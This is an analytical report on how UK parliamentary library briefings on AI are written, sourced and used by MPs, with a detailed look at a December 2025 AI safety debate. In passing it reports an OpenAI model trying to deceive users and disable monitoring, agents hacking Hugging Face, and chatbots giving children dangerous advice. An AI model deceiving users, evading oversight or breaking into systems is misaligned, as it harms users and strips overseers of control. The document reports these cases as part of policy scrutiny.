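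The copyright dispute lasted until the bill's final days, when a second reading paper would have been of limited use. In such cases the Library can write a separate paper on the Lords' amendments, as it did for the Armed Forces Bill in November 2026.

The UK government published the required *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* in March 2026. It examined the consultation's four options and some alternatives, as well as transparency and developers' access to data. On 18 March ministers announced that the opt-out was no longer their preferred option. Older briefings that present the opt-out as the government's plan, including the Lords Library's January 2025 paper, are therefore out of date.

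Rights holders were still waiting for a replacement that autumn. In the parliamentary petition *Protect creators' rights*, which had 10,463 signatures, Phelan asked for a legal duty on AI companies to disclose the copyright works they train on. The government replied on 27 August with a much weaker commitment to look at best practice as part of a wider review. Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture committee, complained in a letter of 13 October, *AI and copyright* (2026), that it was unclear which minister was responsible. She also asked when a consultation on digital replicas, due that summer, would begin.

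### Public services, deepfakes and chatbots

The 2024 reading list gave several examples of AI in government and public services. The NHS had £21 million for AI that would help staff read chest X-rays and diagnose strokes, and help patients manage their conditions at home. The Food Standards Agency used AI to help councils decide which food businesses to inspect first, and ministers planned to use AI against fraud. The summary did not report whether any of these tools worked or saved money.

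The Joint Committee on Human Rights later said it had heard about AI that profiled prisoners in ways that disproportionately affected Black and minority ethnic people, and about facial recognition being used in public places without people's consent.

The same committee raised the use of AI to make sexual deepfakes of women and girls. Several laws may apply to these images. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to create such an image of an adult without consent, and the Online Safety Act 2023 puts duties on platforms where people share illegal material. The unused powers in the Crime and Policing Act could also lead to further rules. The Library paper an MP needs on this subject may therefore not have AI in its title. One example is the Library's overview of the Online Safety Act, dated 8 October 2026, four days before the safety briefing.

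Chatbots raise a similar problem, because the Online Safety Act covers some of what they do but Parliament did not write it mainly for them. *Part 1*, a guide to UK AI regulation by the law firm RPC, notes that the communications regulator Ofcom is enforcing the Act as it applies to generative AI tools, including chatbots. RPC also expects Ofcom to bear a Commons Library briefing in mind. That would give the briefing more influence than the Library intends. The Library warned in its March 2026 regulation paper that it publishes briefings to support MPs and that nobody should rely on them as legal advice.

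## How MPs use the briefings and how balanced they are

On 10 December 2025 MPs held a 90-minute Westminster Hall debate on AI safety. In his opening speech Iqbal Mohamed, the independent MP for Dewsbury and Batley, named both a Library briefing and a campaign group that had helped him. The speech is a rare chance to see what each contributed.

The House of Commons Library dated its debate pack 9 December, so MPs had about a day to use it. Such short notice was normal. Of the 15 packs on the same page of the Library's list, dated from 2 to 16 December, six came out the day before the debate and the earliest came out a week before. A pack on lifeboats is dated six weeks after its debate, so some dates may mark a revision.

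Other packs cover wider subjects to which AI is relevant. The House of Commons Library published one on technology in public services on 29 August 2024, four days before a debate in the main chamber. Another was for a petition about the Online Safety Act and was dated the day of the AI safety debate.

### What the Library added to the debate

Mohamed thanked two people for helping him prepare, both from PauseAI, which campaigns to pause development of the most powerful AI systems. He also urged all MPs to read the briefing PauseAI had sent them, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2025). His opening speech did not mention the Library's debate pack.

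The Library has to serve MPs who want an AI law as well as those who fear that one would drive away investment, so it can't recommend either course. Mohamed wanted a cross-party AI bill and perhaps a select committee on AI. The Library could give him facts to support these proposals but could not argue for them. PauseAI, by contrast, can send its briefing to every MP unasked and tell them what to demand.

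Mohamed told MPs that the Library had "found" that data centres consume 2.5% of the UK's electricity, with a fourfold rise expected by 2030. He quoted both figures correctly from a Library briefing, *Data centres* (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2025), which gives them in its summary.

However, the Library took both figures from other sources. The 2.5%, which was presented in a Commons debate as a Library finding, came from a House of Lords debate on 27 January 2025. The forecast came from the National Energy System Operator, which expected data centres' annual consumption to grow from 5 to 22 terawatt hours.

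The two figures are also hard to reconcile. If 5 terawatt hours were 2.5% of the UK's electricity, the country would use only 200 terawatt hours a year, but it uses considerably more. The two sources probably measured slightly different things, so it would be unwise to multiply 2.5% by four and conclude that data centres will use a tenth of the country's electricity in 2030.

The figures are also for all data centres, including those that handle email and ordinary web searches. Mohamed introduced them by saying that AI was driving unprecedented growth in energy demand, so some listeners may have taken 2.5% to be AI's share.

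Clark and colleagues did warn that forecasts of this kind are uncertain. The International Energy Agency's scenarios for 2030 ranged from 2% to 4.4% of global electricity demand. A review of earlier research found that widely reported studies had tended to overestimate data centres' future energy use, although it accepted that AI might well cause a sharp rise this time. These warnings are on pages 34 and 35, but the summary gives the fourfold rise without qualification, so an MP who read only the summary would not have seen them.

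Mohamed used the statistic to argue that AI strains the electricity grid and slows the move to renewable energy. This was a side issue, because he had defined the subject of the debate as the possibility of AI directly harming or killing people. For his main argument, which did not depend on the Library's figures, he quoted the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction.

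Several later speakers cited charities and research organisations:

- **Anneliese Dodds** (Labour) used research by the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes, which found that 72% of the public would feel more comfortable with AI if it were properly regulated.
- **Ben Lake** (Plaid Cymru) cited Apollo Research, which tests AI models, on an OpenAI model that had tried to deceive users and disable monitoring.
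- **Emily Darlington** (Labour) cited the Molly Rose Foundation, an online safety charity, on dangerous advice that chatbots and voice assistants had given to children.

A neutral briefing would probably have helped MPs most with facts they were unsure about, such as how far the Online Safety Act covers chatbots. Dodds, Victoria Collins (Liberal Democrat) and Ben Spencer (Conservative) all raised doubts about this.

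MPs also gave different impressions of what the technology secretary had told the science committee days earlier. Chi Onwurah, its chair, said the minister had assured the committee of legislation where it was needed but had not committed to an AI bill. Spencer said the minister had suggested there would be no generally applicable AI law in this Parliament. The accounts are compatible, but Spencer's sounds much more like a refusal. A Library briefing could have helped by quoting the minister's words.

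### Why citations undercount use

Other parliamentary researchers also rely on the Library's AI papers. The House of Lords Library used them for its definitions in 2023, and POST's *What are data centres and how sustainable are they?* refers readers to the Library's data centres briefing for planning law and resilience.

Lawyers read the papers too. In *How is AI being used in UK government?*, Whittaker introduced clients of the law firm Burges Salmon to a Library paper on AI in government departments, and repeated the paper's caveat that it was "not a comprehensive list". Osborne Clarke's February 2026 update, *Artificial intelligence*, listed a Library report on labelling AI-generated content.

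*Powering the Future*, by the law firm CMS, wrongly described the Library's data centres briefing as a new government paper. The mistake is serious because the briefing includes industry estimates and criticism of the sector that ministers had not endorsed, so a client could have been misled about government policy.

Counting mentions of the Library in Hansard, the official record of debates, would miss most of MPs' use of it, because they often state facts without naming a source. Mohamed attributed the claim that AI puts up to 8 million UK jobs at risk only to "independent analysis", and gave no source for a rise of more than 450% in scams using generative AI. Backbenchers who spoke after him had three minutes each, which also discouraged careful referencing.

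The Library's private answers are even harder to trace, because an MP who uses one in a speech does not have to say where it came from. MPs' staff also use research for letters to constituents, questions to ministers and meetings that never appear in Hansard. w4mp's *Artificial intelligence (AI) and employment*, on a website for people who work for MPs, links to a POST briefing that staff can use without anyone else knowing. Maisuria's survey does not solve this problem, because it covered the research service's staff, not MPs.

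Campaigners' influence is just as hard to trace. Sarah Russell, a Labour MP, noticed people from the campaign group ControlAI in the public gallery during the debate, but their presence doesn't show which speeches they had influenced. Mohamed was unusually open about PauseAI's help. Other MPs may have used PauseAI's briefing or the Library's pack without saying so, so counting mentions cannot show which had more influence.

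### Whose views the papers include

In the March 2026 edition of *AI regulation in the UK*, Rough gave about ten pages to government policy and one to stakeholders' views. A paper about government policy has to describe that policy, so the difference isn't necessarily a sign of bias. But one page is very little space to cover how companies, charities, academics and unions disagree with ministers and with one another.

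The 17 sources linked in the web summary of *AI safety*, dated 12 October 2026, allow a more exact test. The table below separates the sources in the part explaining AI safety and its risks from those in the part on governance. It counts Acts of Parliament and Hansard as official sources, and the personal website of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as an industry source.

| Type of source | Meaning and risks | Governance | Total |
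|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Industry | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Academic | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Press | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Charitable foundation | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Political party | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Trade union | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | 9 | 17 |

Rough uses a good mixture of sources to explain the risks, but her account of governance relies much more on the government. Six of its nine links are to official sources, a seventh is to Labour's manifesto, and none is to an academic, charity or union. Official documents are the right source for what ministers promised and which powers they have taken, but they are poor evidence of whether the government's approach is working.

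Sometimes the only source is an interested party. Rough linked to OpenAI's report for the details of how its agents hacked Hugging Face, but to nothing from Hugging Face. Two of the three links in the paragraph on superintelligence concern people at Anthropic, which is developing very advanced AI. Their warnings deserve attention, but the paragraph would have been more balanced with a link to a researcher who thinks the danger is exaggerated.

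Rough, however, took only the factual description of the summer's incidents from the ministerial statement. She left out the government's promotional language, including the claim that AI is "one of the defining technologies of our age" and Narayan's wish for Britain to seize the opportunity.

The summary of the data centres briefing is uneven in another way. On water, Clark and colleagues reported both the Environment Agency's complaint about the lack of data and the industry's reply that British data centres use less water than American ones. On whether data centres can withstand cyberattacks and power cuts, they included only one outside opinion, from techUK, the industry's trade association, which considers those built to international standards highly resilient.

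### Which risks get space

Rough gave about 250 words of the safety summary to particular risks: about 100 to superintelligence, just over 70 to misuse, just under 60 to bias and 20 to lack of transparency. Superintelligence had the longest passage, but risks from existing systems got more space altogether. This is a reasonable division for a short introduction, given how much attention superintelligence now gets from governments and AI companies.

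It is more surprising that Rough's summary does not mention chatbots, children, jobs or copyright. In the December 2025 debate, ten months before the summary was written, at least six MPs talked about chatbots in connection with mental health, suicide or self-harm. Others raised job losses and the use of novelists' work to train AI. Some of these subjects have their own Library papers, and "safety" can't include everything, but any ordinary meaning of the word surely includes harm to someone who follows a chatbot's advice.

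Members' questions can also determine which risks get a paper. The House of Lords Library wrote about losing control of autonomous AI after a member tabled a question quoting a warning from the head of MI5. Its briefing mentioned bias, misinformation and privacy in one sentence and referred readers to its 2023 paper. That was a sensible response to the question, but the space each risk received is a misleading measure of its importance.

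### Listing views without weighing them

MPs may not learn from a list of opposing opinions which side has better evidence, as some of Maisuria's interviewees recognised. For example, an MP cannot tell from Rough's passage on the superintelligence debate whether experts are evenly divided or one side is a small minority.

The House of Commons Library does not adopt any of the views it reports, and it has good reason to be cautious. If one of its officials told MPs that human extinction was a serious possibility, or that it was science fiction, many of them would stop trusting the Library on the subject.

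Select committees have more freedom than the Library to judge the law because their members are politicians who take evidence and put their names to the conclusions. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, for example, called the legal landscape for AI "patchy and confused". The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded that the most capable models were advancing faster than our ability to manage the risks. The Library's briefings are better for MPs who want to learn what the law is.

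An author can still report the weight of evidence without giving a personal opinion. Clark and colleagues did this for electricity by reviewing past forecasts, which gave MPs a reason to be sceptical of the highest predictions. The review was much more useful than the list of conflicting views before it, which an MP could do little with alone. The list was about DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model whose developer had reportedly used far fewer resources than its American rivals. Some commentators thought DeepSeek meant AI would need less energy than expected. Others replied that greater efficiency would lead more people to use AI, or that DeepSeek used more energy when answering questions.

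Rough could do something similar for superintelligence, for example by reporting a survey of AI researchers and explaining its limitations. The Library's 2017 paper on AI and automation cited such a survey. MPs would then know how common each view was among researchers, though not who was right.

### Gaps left by the parliamentary timetable

The Library gives priority to bills and scheduled debates, so a full briefing on an important development in AI may be delayed. Rough's briefing, which describes the July hack of Hugging Face, came out 35 days after the minister's statement to MPs.

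The Library had noticed the statement much sooner. The Hansard link in Rough's briefing includes a tracking code from a Library current awareness bulletin of 11 September, four days after the minister spoke. Producing a reviewed briefing took another month. That is a reasonable time for a new paper on a difficult subject, but an MP who wanted to question the minister in September would have needed a private answer from the Library or help from someone else.

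The general paper on AI regulation is updated more slowly, with more than six months between its March and October 2026 versions. There may have been revisions in between, but MPs could not be sure that the paper included the latest announcement.

The House of Commons Library has limited research time, and keeping an account of AI permanently up to date would take researchers away from other work. The parliamentary timetable does not determine every topic it covers, however. The papers on government departments' use of AI and on content labelling cover general policy rather than a particular bill. The labelling paper was available by February 2026, about two months after Collins asked the minister about labelling in the AI safety debate, though there is no evidence that the question prompted it.

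The Library could easily reduce the problem by adding a short dated note to a briefing when something important happens, such as the business committee's November report. At present, the data centres briefing carries a warning that papers "are not necessarily updated to reflect subsequent changes". It was near the top of the Library's technology list on 2 December 2026, which suggests it was recently revised. An MP who wants to repeat Mohamed's electricity figures should therefore check the new version first.
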